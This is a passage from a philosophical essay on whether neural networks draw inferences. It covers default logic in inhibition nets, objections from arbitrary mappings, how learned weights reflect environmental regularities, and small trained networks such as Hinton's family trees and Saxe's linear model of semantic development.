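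Leitgeb then matched classes of nets to systems of default logic that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor defined in 1990. To do this, he assigned a set of nodes to every sentence of a simple language. The set for "A and B" contains all the nodes for A and all the nodes for B. He justified this by treating nodes as feature detectors. If one node detects red things and another detects large things, both are on for something red and large.

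| Inhibition nets in which … | Logic | What the logic requires |
|---|---|---|
| every sentence, as an input, leads to one settled state | C | the three basic laws, and two rules for handling logically related sentences |
| in addition, connections form no cycles | CL | also, sentences that imply one another in a circle all imply one another |
| in addition, the nodes that carry content meet a further condition, with rules for "or" and "not" | P | also, if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then "A or B" ⇒ C |
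| the condition for C holds and there is no inhibition | CM | the laws of C, and full monotonicity |
| the conditions for P hold and there is no inhibition | M | the laws of C, and if A ⇒ B, then not-B ⇒ not-A |

A network needs inhibition to withdraw a default conclusion when new information arrives, such as dropping "fly" when the bird turns out to be a penguin. But inhibition can also break the law for "or". Under this law, if robins normally fly and gulls normally fly, then something that is either a robin or a gull normally flies. The law can fail because Balkenius and Gärdenfors take the pattern for "A or B" to be the overlap of the patterns for A and B. Suppose A consists of units 1 and 2, and B of units 2 and 3. Units 1 and 3 each strongly excite unit 4, while unit 2 weakly inhibits it. Either pattern activates unit 4, but their overlap is unit 2 alone, which inhibits it. Leitgeb's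 further condition excludes such cases.

The theorems show that every net in a class obeys the corresponding logic, and that for every consistent set of conditionals that obeys the logic, the class includes a net with exactly those conditionals. A consistent set can still be wrong about the world. "Birds normally cannot fly, but penguins can" belongs to a consistent set, so some net goes from "bird" to "cannot fly" and obeys all the laws that a net with more accurate conditionals obeys. The laws govern how default conclusions fit together, but accord also requires the premise to support the conclusion.

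### Are the state changes inferences?

Leitgeb thinks these state changes are inferences, and his argument depends on attributing two kinds of belief to a net. An active pattern is a belief about the present situation, such as that there is a bird nearby. The layout of the connections holds general beliefs, such as that birds normally fly. A net has this general belief if, whenever all it believes is that there is a bird, it settles in a state that contains the pattern for "it can fly". He treats the input as the premise and the settled state as the conclusion. The net reaches the same settled state whatever it was doing beforehand, so the conclusion depends only on the premise. The net's beliefs are also minimally rational, because a net that believes two sentences also believes their conjunction and whatever follows from them by modus ponens (the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q").

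Leitgeb's book *Inference on the low level* (2005) is about agents that draw conclusions without considering reasons that might justify them. A cat that sees a bird pecking at grain can infer in this sense that the bird can fly. Leitgeb therefore assesses the cat's inferences by their reliability, without requiring the cat to take its premise to support its conclusion. Assessing reliability requires comparing the inferences with the world, and the laws of default logic do not provide that comparison.

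Gärdenfors, in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, is more cautious about the networks he had studied with Balkenius. He thinks one can describe the same network in two ways. At the level of units, there are only associations, and he considers it a kind of category error to speak of inferences there. Inferences appear when one ignores the details of the process and looks at how the content of the input relates to the content of the settled state. Even so, he places his notion of inference in the associationist tradition and says it fits the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "activated associations which mimic inference". Gärdenfors and Leitgeb agree on nearly all the mathematics but disagree about whether obeying the laws of default logic is enough for a process to count as inference.

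### Conditionals in trained networks

Both approaches keep the connections fixed, so these results do not depend on learning. A group of Italian researchers that includes Laura Giordano has applied default logic to trained networks. In *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues use a trained network's input-output behaviour to work out which conditionals are true of it.

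Some inputs are more typical of a category than others, as measured by how strongly they activate the category's output unit. Suppose a network has learned to classify pictures of animals, with one output unit for birds and another for animals that fly. Pictures of robins and gulls activate the bird unit at 0.9, and pictures of penguins activate it at 0.6, so robins and gulls are the most typical birds. "Birds normally fly" is then true of the network if the pictures most typical of birds also strongly activate the unit for flying. Each category has its own ordering, so a penguin can be an untypical bird and a very typical swimmer. *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation of Neural Network* (2023) checks such statements using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program searches for the combinations of facts that satisfy a set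 of rules.

Such a check can reveal something new about a trained network, for example that it treats bats as typical birds. But it does not identify a transition from one state to another. In a standard classifier, the output units do not affect one another. The units for birds and flying may both respond to wings, without any state for "bird" causing a state for "can fly". The conditional would still be true of the network's behaviour.

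The same group also treats each connection in a multilayer network as a conditional whose strength is the connection's weight. This brings the logic closer to the mechanism, but every unit must then have a content, including the hidden units that nobody has labelled. Many hidden units respond to several unrelated things, or contribute to a pattern that has a content only as a whole. Leitgeb holds that one generally cannot read any content into a single connection of his nets, because a general belief depends on the whole arrangement. The weighted conditionals may therefore describe a trained network's calculations exactly without being things that the network has learned about the world.

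### The objection from free mappings

All these results depend on an interpretation that assigns contents to states. If any interpretation is allowed, almost anything obeys the laws of a logic. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation, because one can pair the object's successive states with the steps of the computation. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as a word-processing program.

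In the same way, we can interpret a stone warming in the morning sun as reasoning about birds. On the first day, we label its state at nine o'clock "bird" and its warmer state at ten "bird that can fly". The next day, we label the state at nine "penguin" and the state at ten "bird that cannot fly". Under this scheme, the stone draws the default conclusion that a bird can fly on the first day and correctly withholds it on the second.

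*Interpreted dynamical systems and qualitative laws* (Leitgeb 2005) proves similar theorems for dynamical systems in general, which include logic programs and evolutionary systems as well as neural networks. Few people would conclude that a population of moths makes inferences as natural selection changes its colour. The choice of interpretation also partly determines whether Leitgeb's inhibition nets obey a logic. In one of his examples, a certain input can make two nodes switch on and off together for ever, so that no conclusion follows. The net still obeys its logic because no sentence is assigned that input as its pattern. Leitgeb also says that his rules for "or" and "not" are less well motivated than his other rules, and that he introduced them mainly to obtain the theorem for P.

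The usual replies to Putnam and Searle restrict which mappings count. David Chalmers and others have argued that a system carries out a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the way the computation specifies. The bird network meets this condition. Its "penguin" unit keeps "fly" off through a connection, and without that connection, holding "penguin" active would activate "fly". The stone has no separate part for penguins, so it has no such connection.

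The mapping must also hold for inputs that never occurred. The definition of A ⇒ B already requires this, because it describes what the network would do if someone held A active. The labels for the stone were based on its past behavior, and they do not predict how it would have behaved on the first day if it had started in the "penguin" state. Someone could add labels for every way the stone might have been disturbed, so the counterfactual requirement works best alongside the requirement for separate interacting parts.

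Both restrictions rule out the stone, but neither determines what the three units of the bird network represent. As with Fodor and Pylyshyn's two nodes, one could change the labels and leave every transition the same. The transitions would be just as sensible if the labels were "match", "wet match" and "lights when struck" instead of "bird", "penguin" and "fly". If the labels were "square", "small square" and "purple", the network would obey the same laws, but its transitions would not be sensible, because being a square is no evidence of being purple. So whether the network meets the requirement of accord depends on which labels are correct.

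For this reason, researchers have to fix the interpretation on independent grounds before they look for a logic. Balkenius and Gärdenfors compare a network that infers by spreading activation to a person who bids at an auction by raising a hand. The same movement in an empty room is not a bid, because there is no auction. In a network, a pattern would mean "bird" because of the same facts that make any state a representation, such as how later processing uses it. In a classifier, the labels in the training data determine what the output units stand for. In the Othello network, probes had identified the states that represent discs before anyone altered the represented board, so the predicted moves could have turned out wrong.

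Günther (2014), in *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism*, takes Leitgeb's theorems to show something stronger, that any dynamical system that computes with distributed representations can also be described as a symbolic system that draws nonmonotonic inferences. But the theorems apply only to systems whose interpretation meets certain conditions. One condition is that the states are ordered by how much information they contain, and Günther calls it an open question whether the states of actual neural networks have such an ordering. In a 2007 talk, announced in the University of Oxford's *Networks and Conditional Reasoning* (2007), Leitgeb considered which properties of the world, if any, the conditionals in a network track.

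Passing all these tests would show only which states a network's transitions lead to. The eight-row table above gives the same conclusions as the bird network and obeys the same laws. A clerk who looked up each answer in the table would also reach those conclusions, without knowing what a penguin is. The bird network gets penguins right only because the person who chose its weights already knew about them. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network, so if its transitions match what the premises support, the explanation has to come from its training.

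## The argument that training on an environment makes connections follow inferential relations

Training might produce the bird network's negative connection from "penguin" to "fly" without anyone's help. If most birds in the examples fly and the penguins never do, a learning procedure will tend to find weights that reflect this. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that transitions that arise in this way are inferences, or close to it. One can set out their reasoning in four premises:

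1. The environment contains regularities among the things that a network's states represent.
2. Learning makes the weights mirror those regularities.
3. Those regularities are what make one state of affairs evidence for another.
4. A transition that exists because one state of affairs is evidence for another is an inference.

If the weights reflect regularities in the environment, and those regularities make rain evidence of a wet street, then the network's transitions will generally lead to things that the evidence supports, which satisfies the requirement of accord. The argument would also provide explanation by content, because it gives a reason why the transitions match the evidence.

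### Weights as constraints between hypotheses

In the 1980s, *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, proposed treating each unit of a network as a hypothesis (for example, that a certain feature is present) and each connection as a constraint between two hypotheses. The connection is positive if one feature should be present whenever the other is, and negative if it should be absent. The size of the weight gives the strength of the constraint, and input from outside the network is evidence for or against a hypothesis.

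They illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing either left or right. Sixteen units stand for hypotheses about the corners, eight for each way of seeing the drawing. Each unit excites its three neighbours in the same interpretation and inhibits two competing units in the other. The units can be on or off in 65,536 combinations, but with weak input the network almost always settles into one of two, each a complete and consistent cube. With strong input it occasionally settles into an impossible cube with two front faces.

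A single number measures how well a state satisfies the constraints:

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢaᵢ

The first sum runs over pairs of units and the second over single units. A pair of active units raises G if the connection between them is positive and lowers it if the connection is negative. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that if weights are the same in both directions and units change one at a time, the network always moves towards states with a higher G. The network as a whole therefore settles into an interpretation whose parts fit together, even though each unit responds only to its own input.

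Rumelhart and his colleagues chose the weights of the cube network by hand, but set the weights of a second network from data. They asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and to say which of 40 descriptors, such as "oven" or "small", applied to each. This gave them 80 descriptions, 16 for each type of room. When they switched on "ceiling" and "oven", the network switched on "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", and ended with a description of a typical kitchen. The network's 40 units, one for each descriptor, have about a trillion possible states, but when it started from a single descriptor it always reached one of five states, roughly one for each type of room.

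The network could also combine features of different rooms. With "bed" and "sofa" both on, it settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, although its default bedroom was medium-sized and its default living room very large. The step from "oven" to "refrigerator" is reasonable, and the network made it only because of the frequencies in the descriptions. This supports the claim that regularities can supply evidence. It is weaker support for the claim about learning, because Rumelhart and colleagues calculated the weights with a formula instead of training the network. They also altered the data slightly to bring out certain points.

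### What a weight records about dogs and animals

Their formula comes from a Bayesian analysis of how probable it is that one unit should be on, given the state of another:

w = ln [P(both on) × P(both off) / (P(only the first on) × P(only the second on))]

This is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of something are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The odds ratio is the odds of one thing when the other is present divided by its odds when the other is absent. The weight is zero if the two are independent, because the ratio is then 1, and positive if they tend to occur together.

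Suppose a network has one unit for dogs and one for animals, and its training data consist of 1,000 scenes:

| | Animal | No animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 0 |
| No dog | 300 | 600 |

The zero makes the weight infinite, because the formula divides by it. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count:

w = ln [(100.5 × 600.5) / (0.5 × 300.5)] ≈ 6.0

Exchanging "dog" and "animal" leaves the formula unchanged, so the weight is the same in both directions. The evidence is not. Every scene with a dog has an animal in it, but only a quarter of the scenes with an animal have a dog. A unit's bias, a constant input that it receives whatever the other units are doing, can account for the difference. Let each unit's bias be the logarithm of its odds when the other unit is off. Adding the weight then gives the log odds when the other unit is on, and the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds x into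 a probability:

| Step | Bias | Bias plus weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "dog" to "animal" | −0.7 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| from "animal" to "dog" | −7.1 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

So a symmetric connection can support an asymmetric pair of transitions, but only with the right biases. Rumelhart and colleagues based each unit's bias on how often the unit is on overall. With the same data, their rule gives "dog" a bias of −2.2. Adding the connection's weight of 6.0 gives 3.8, which raises the probability of a dog given an animal to 0.98, so the network would go from almost any animal to a dog. The overall frequency of dogs already reflects the scenes that contain animals, so the weight counts the same evidence a second time.

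Adding 0.5 is also a choice, because the counts show only that the weight should be large. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided infinite weights by assuming that every event has a probability of at least 0.00001, which here would give a weight of about 9.9 instead of 6.0.

A correlation without exceptions would produce the same table. Suppose that all 100 dogs wear collars, and that 300 of the scenes without a dog contain a cat with a collar. The connection from "dog" to "collar" also gets a weight of 6.0, although being a dog entails being an animal and does not entail wearing a collar. One scene with a collarless dog would lower the weight for "collar" to 4.9, while no possible scene could lower the weight for "animal" in this way. The learner cannot discover this difference from the scenes it has seen, so it can learn that dogs are always animals without learning that they must be.

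### Prediction in place of proof

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, notes that many networks have the task of inferring missing information about their environment from partial information. His examples include the depth of an object, the future position of a moving object, and the propositions that a text implies. He argues that if we treat these tasks as statistical inference, we can prove that the computations of suitable networks are valid, in a sense comparable to a logician's proof that a rule of inference preserves truth.

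Smolensky thinks learning also explains how a thinker comes to know that if P then Q. A rule of logic accounts for the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", but not for that knowledge. In a network, learning supplies the knowledge and also makes the step possible. Like the rules of Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine, the processes inside a trained network do not depend directly on whether its states are true. They lead to correct predictions because learning has extracted information about the environment and stored it in the weights. Learning matches form to meaning in the network, as a designer did in the tape machine.

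This does not make every connection a small inference. Smolensky calls connections soft constraints, because the others can outweigh any one of them. Soft constraints have consequences only as a whole set, unlike a hard rule, which has consequences on its own. Adding constraints can also stop the network from reaching a conclusion it used to reach.

The weights also do more than record how often two things occur together. Smolensky points out that the right strength for one connection usually depends on all the others. Suppose two microphones detect barking, each is connected to a unit for "dog", and they always agree, so the second adds no evidence to the first. The log odds of a dog are −2 when neither microphone picks up a bark and 1 when both do, so a bark should add 3. If each connection had a weight of 3, the network would arrive at log odds of 4, a probability of 0.98, instead of the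 correct 0.73. A learning procedure that reduces errors will instead find weights that add up to 3, perhaps 1.5 each. A single microphone would need a weight of 3, even though its signal would occur together with dogs exactly as often.

The weight of such a connection also depends on what other evidence the network has, which is a reason to doubt that the connection is an association in the strict sense. This reason is fairly weak, though, because one can widen the notion of association to cover competition between cues, and the learner still has only frequencies to learn from.

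Smolensky's account of what makes a state accurate is harder to accept. He counts a system's internal states as true representations to the extent that the system meets its goals, so a state in a predictive network is accurate if it leads to correct predictions. This comes close to making the conclusion true by definition, because any successful network's transitions would then start from accurate states. He also says that one generally cannot trace a failure to a particular state, but an inference needs a premise that can be false on its own. In the Othello network, researchers could change the representation of one square's colour to a false one and predict what followed, which suggests that the problem is more with Smolensky's theory of content than with networks.

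### Regularities that mislead

A network learns the regularities in its training examples, which may not hold in the world. A falling barometer does not cause a storm but is good evidence of one, so a network that learns this connection has learned something useful. But suppose that all the dogs in the 1,000 scenes happen to be on grass and that grass is rare in the other scenes. Learning will then produce a strong connection from "grass" to "dog", by the same process that produced the one from "dog" to "animal", and the network will wrongly activate "dog" when shown an empty football pitch.

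This shows that training cannot guarantee that connections follow inferential relations, but people also generalise from poor samples. Someone who has seen only white swans may infer that the next swan will be white, and nobody would say that they merely associate swans with whiteness. A defender of the argument can therefore call the step from grass to dogs a bad inference.

The defender then has to explain why the link between salt and pepper is not also a bad inference. Treating units as hypotheses helps somewhat, since a hypothesis about what is on the table can serve as a premise and the bare concept of salt cannot. But the formula for the weights would give the same number in both cases, because it uses only the frequencies with which two units are on or off, and these do not determine whether the units represent claims or concepts. So even if the argument is right about weights, the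 defender needs a separate account of what the states represent.

Learning can also make a transition worse without providing any evidence against it. Children often say "went" correctly when they are very young, then say "goed" for a period. Smolensky explains this using a network model by Rumelhart and McClelland. At first, the learner knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and its connections reliably produce "went". When it then encounters many regular verbs, the connections that add "-ed" become strong enough to interfere with "went". With further training, the learner acquires new connections that cancel the "-ed" for "go".

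Smolensky describes this as nonmonotonic inference, but it differs from the penguin case. Learning that the past tense of "walk" is "walked" gives a child little reason to give up "went", especially if the child still hears it every day. The transition changes because different verbs share the same connections, not because of the contents of the two states.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on learning

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept much of the claim that learning mirrors the environment. They say that, in the limit, the statistical relations among a network's states match those among the events the states represent. They object that if a trained network goes from "A and B" to "A", the reason will typically be a correlation between the activity of the two nodes, or between both of them and a feedback signal. The fact that "A" is part of "A and B" plays no role. With different training data, the same procedure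 could have produced a transition from "A and B" to "not-A".

They accept that newer learning methods are more powerful than the simple association of ideas. Hidden units can detect abstract patterns that earlier networks missed. But they argue that these methods are still sensitive to frequency and insensitive to the structure of what the network represents.

Giving the representations parts would not solve the problem by itself. David Hume, who thought that association governs much of mental life, took ideas to be like pictures, and the parts of a picture of a horse are generally pictures of parts of a horse. But association can only change how likely one idea is to follow another, so it cannot take an idea apart and use the pieces. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to "having the can but not the opener". Hume got around the problem by also giving the mind a faculty of imagination, which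 could combine the ideas of a horse and a horn into the idea of a unicorn.

Their objection has more force for some transitions than for others. Rain is evidence of a wet street because rain usually wets the street. If it usually evaporated before it reached the ground, it would be poor evidence, so a learner should be sensitive to how often the two occur together. "A and B", by contrast, supports "A" however the world turns out. A learner can still pick up this transition from accurate examples, because "A" is true in every one where "A and B" is true. But this regularity is a consequence of the entailment and does not explain it. The third premise of the argument therefore holds for much ordinary evidence but fails for logic.

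Some connectionists accepted this division. In a 1986 report to the US National Science Foundation, McClelland, Feldman and others described their models as implementing an "evidential logic", in contrast to the symbolic logic of ordinary computing. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that an evidential logic would have to preserve most of the theorems of symbolic logic, and that a classical machine could run it. They say the difficulty is that nobody has such a logic.

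Probability theory, the source of the log odds ratio, is an obvious candidate, but it partly supports their reply. By the laws of probability, "A and B" can never be more probable than "A", and this follows from the structure of the two propositions without any data. A network with separate nodes for them, and weights fitted to a limited sample, can easily break this law for some inputs. It would need enough examples to learn separately, for each pair of propositions, a rule that the theory gives for all pairs. A formula for a single connection cannot settle whether training can ever produce a transition that works for every content of the same form, which is the question of systematicity.

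### Whether content explains a learned connection

One could object that the content of the states does not explain the connection between them, even if the connection matches the evidence perfectly. When the state for rain activates the state for a slippery road, the immediate cause is an activation multiplied by a weight, and the weight has its value because of what happened during training. On this objection, the training statistics and the network's current activations and weights fully explain why one state activates the other.

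The philosopher Fred Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause explains why something happens at a particular time. A structuring cause explains why a system is arranged so that one kind of event leads to another. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature that bends its metal strip. The structuring cause is what led the engineer to connect the strip to the switch, namely that the strip's bend indicates the temperature.

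According to Dretske, learning can do what an engineer does and make an internal state a cause of behaviour because of what that state indicates. In the network that predicts slippery roads, training gave the hidden unit that is active in rain a strong connection to the output because its activity correlated with rain, and rain made the roads slippery. If its activity had correlated with the day of the week instead, the connection would have stayed weak. The correlation with rain is also what made the unit an indicator of rain, so an explanation of the connection by past statistics gives the details of the explanation by content and doesn't compete with it.

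This is a good reply to the objection as stated, but it has some awkward consequences. What the unit indicated in the past explains why the connection exists, but it does not help cause today's transition. If a neighbour's hose activates the unit tomorrow, the output will follow in the same way. And if a computer fault produced a second network with exactly the same weights, the two networks would respond identically to every input, but none of the second network's connections would exist because of what any unit had indicated. If inference requires a structuring cause of this kind, only the first network makes inferences, and nobody could tell which network that was by examining the weights.

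Dretske's account is also mainly about how an internal state affects behaviour, while an inference leads from one state with content to another. The account extends to inference only if training strengthened the connection between two states because what the first represents supports what the second represents. Backpropagation changes a connection between two hidden units according to its effect on errors at the output, not according to whether the second hidden state was true when the first was. A connection between two hidden states might survive because it supports a correct conclusion, or because it cancels an error that another connection introduced. The contents of the two states explain the connection only in the first case.

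Terence Horgan and John Tienson give a version of the argument that relies less on individual connections. They hold that training shapes a network as a whole so that its transitions suit the contents of its states. In the room network, for example, the weights together ensure that a state representing a bed and a sofa leads to one representing a large room, though no single connection represents the generalisation that a bedroom with a sofa is usually large.

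This fits networks with hidden layers better than an account that treats each connection separately. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because a network's overall success does not show why it makes any particular transition. Training might have shaped the network as a whole to produce correct outputs, while some intermediate steps suit their contents only by accident. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the intermediate states, as they did with the Othello network.

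### Text and checked answers as an environment

The examples so far involve dogs, rain and rooms, but a language model's environment consists mainly of text. The room network's data also consisted of descriptions, which two people gave of rooms they had imagined, so its weights reflected regularities in what those people thought about rooms. As long as they were right about kitchens, a step from "oven" to "refrigerator" would also fit real kitchens.

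Most text is a less reliable guide to how things are. The two people had to answer yes or no for all 40 descriptors, so they confirmed that kitchens have ceilings, but someone who writes freely about a kitchen seldom mentions the ceiling because readers take it for granted. Similarly, a writer may be more likely to comment on a street that stayed dry in the rain than on one that got wet. Text also contains fiction, errors and lies. Its frequencies depend both on how things are and on what people think worth saying, so a model that matched them directly would sometimes get the strength of the evidence wrong.

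Whether a learned connection follows an inferential relation also depends on what the model's states represent. If a song mentions rain and wet streets in the same line, the word "rain" is good evidence that "street" will come soon. The step from "rain" to "street" is then sound for a network whose states represent words, but if its states represent the weather, the same step is accurate only by coincidence. We can't use the argument from training to distinguish these cases until something else determines whether a state represents the word or the rain.

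Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out solutions to problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the results. This environment differs from ordinary text because training makes the steps of successful solutions more likely, whether or not people often write them. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, which for many problems depends on whether the steps support one another. So although reward can strengthen associations, a step is not an association just because it was rewarded.

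However, the check covers only the result. If a problem has four possible answers, a random guess gets the reward a quarter of the time. A sound method that succeeds 90% of the time will get more reward over many problems, and training will tend to favour it. But if a shortcut gives the right answer to every problem in the training set, it gets at least as much reward as sound reasoning and takes fewer steps. So whether this stage strengthens steps because they are good depends on whether the problems include enough cases in which bad steps fail.

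Researchers also disagree about whether such training creates new reasoning ability or makes a model use its existing ability more often. Settling this requires giving both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem, because a model that usually fails on a single attempt may still be able to solve the problem. For example, if the original model finds a sound solution in 1% of its attempts and the trained model in 60%, the original model still has an 87% chance of finding one at least once in 200 attempts.

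If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing has an 18% chance of producing it at least once in 200 attempts, so someone has to check the steps as well as the answer. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a model that never succeeds in 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of about 0.3%. Only a large and reliable difference on problems that the original model almost never solves would show that the ability is new.

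The argument from training does not depend much on which side is right, because recruitment in Dretske's sense does not require learning to create the state or step that it recruits. If a model could already take a sound step on rare occasions, and now takes it regularly because it leads to correct answers, then the step's success explains why the model now takes it regularly. Regularities in text would have to explain how the model became able to take the step at all.

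## What small trained networks learn from the structure of their data

It is hard to measure how closely a language model's transitions follow the inferential relations in ordinary text, because nobody can list all of those relations. For a small invented world, researchers can. They can then train a network on most of the world's facts, leave out some that follow from the rest, and count how many of the missing facts the network supplies.

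### Two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to activate the output units for everyone who completed the fact, in this case Margaret and Jennifer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees and tested it on the other four.

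Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Colin had more in common with his sister than with anyone else. But activity from the 24 person units had to pass through a layer of only six units. After 1,500 passes through the training facts, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another varied with a person's generation, and another with their branch of the family. The training facts never mentioned generations or branches, but the network developed units for them because both help to predict who is related to whom.

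Hinton suggests that hidden units can use such features to perform what he calls micro-inferences. For example, a unit might become active when the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, as "has husband" does in these conventional families. The unit would then activate "old" in the network's description of the second person. It would help store many facts, and would also apply to a new person once the network represented her as old.

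The network got all four missing facts right in one run and three in another with different starting weights. Direct links between people could not have produced these results. In training, the person in each test question had occurred with other people but never with the right answer, so the person and the answer were negatively correlated.

The network answered seven of eight test questions correctly, but that is a small sample, and it may not have worked out all seven answers from facts about kinship. Since the two family trees match, it could have filled in a missing English fact from the Italian equivalent. In all four test cases, the output unit for the matching person in the other family was slightly active. Using the other tree this way would be a kind of analogy, which is more than an association between two people, but it would not show that the network works out who someone's aunt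 is from facts about parents and sisters. Hinton also identified the features by inspecting weights and did not change a unit's activity to see whether the answer changed.

### Plants, animals and a property called "queem"

David Rumelhart extended Hinton's design to general knowledge. His network receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to activate the right attributes, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) uses variants of this network to explain how children acquire concepts.

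One of their simulations comes close to directly testing whether such learning is associative. They invented 16 items with six properties each, and every property belonged to exactly four items. Half of the properties always occurred together in the same four items, and the rest were scattered. The network learned the clustered properties much faster, and its internal states grouped the items by them. Items and properties occurred together equally often for both kinds of property, so that frequency cannot explain the difference. The difference arises because properties that vary together push the weights in the same direction, while the effects of scattered ones tend to cancel out.

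This sensitivity helps a network draw better conclusions from evidence, because in nature feathers, wings and hollow bones occur together, so each is evidence of the others. It can also override the facts, causing errors that a mere record of pairings would not contain. In another simulation, the network still activated "has leaves" for the pine after receiving the correct answer 150 times, because most of the other plants had leaves. It also failed to activate "can sing" for the canary, the only animal that sang. Rogers and McClelland compare this to children who say that an echidna must have feet, although they agree that the photograph shows none.

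To see how the network extends new knowledge, they taught it that the maple had a property called "queem", changing only the weights into the unit for that property. When the network had trained for 500 rounds before this lesson, it extended "queem" to all the plants. When it had trained for 2,500 rounds, the result depended on the relation. Taught that the maple "can queem", it extended the property to every plant, but taught that the maple "has queem", it extended the property only to the other trees. This fits the training data, in which plants differ in their parts but can all do only one thing, grow. No example had connected "queem" with anything but the maple, so the network extended it based on similarities it had already learned.

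### Learning the strongest patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived equations for a simpler network that shows many of the same effects. The network is linear, meaning each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. For an item x, the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into and out of its one hidden layer.

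What the network learns depends on a table of correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into patterns and gives each a strength s. Saxe and colleagues use four items as an example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strongest pattern represents what all four share. The next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Their strengths are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1.

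If the weights start out small and change slowly, and the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, the amount of a pattern that the network has learned by time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the small amount present at the start and τ is a constant that is larger when learning is slower. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so strong patterns come first. With the strengths above and a₀ = 0.001, the network learns what all four items share by 3.0τ, the difference between animals and plants by 4.3τ, and the difference between the canary and the salmon by 6.9τ. In a network without a hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/a₀), and all the patterns take between 6.9τ and 7.9τ.

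The equations also give the outputs at each stage. In this table, 1 means that the network fully attributes the property to the item, and 0 means that it does not attribute it at all. The last two columns show how strongly the network extends a new property of the canary to the other items, which depends on how similar their hidden states are.

| Patterns learned so far | Canary can move | Canary can fly | Salmon can fly | Canary's new property extended to the salmon | Extended to the oak |
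|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| also animals and plants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| also canary and salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

For a time the network partly attributes flight to the salmon, even though every example has contradicted this. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of error. The gradual narrowing in the last two columns resembles children's development, since young children extend new facts to more distantly related things than older children do.

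Some real regularities are too weak to learn. Suppose a category covers K items and L features in a world of N items and M features. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns it only if

signal-to-noise ratio × KL / √(NM) > 1

where the signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside. With a ratio of 1, a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features gives a threshold of about 1,265 for KL. The network can therefore learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, but a category of 30 and 30 leaves no trace in its weights.

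This theory gives a precise sense in which training makes weights reflect the structure of an environment, but that structure influences the final outputs less than one might expect. After training, networks with and without a hidden layer both reproduce the table of correlations, so they give the same outputs for the items they have learned. The hidden layer makes a lasting difference only for new cases. Without it, learning something new about the canary would change only the canary's own connections, and the network's outputs for the salmon would stay the same.

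Even for new cases, the linear network uses the same measure of similarity for every kind of property. It therefore extends "is warm-blooded" from the canary to the salmon exactly as strongly as it extends "lives in the kitchen". Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't do computations that depend on context, work out causes or assign items to roles in an event.

### Tracking a hidden process

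In those experiments, the network learned facts directly. A predictor may instead have to infer something that never appears in its data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities for both. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule:

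η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The simplest example is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It is in state S₀ before the 0, S₁ before the 1, and S_R before the random bit. At first, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 0, it may have come from S₀, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case the process is now in S₁. Or it may have been the random bit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case the process is now in S₀. Dividing both by their sum gives 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀. If the next token is 1, the process cannot have been in S₀,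 so it must now be in S_R.

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
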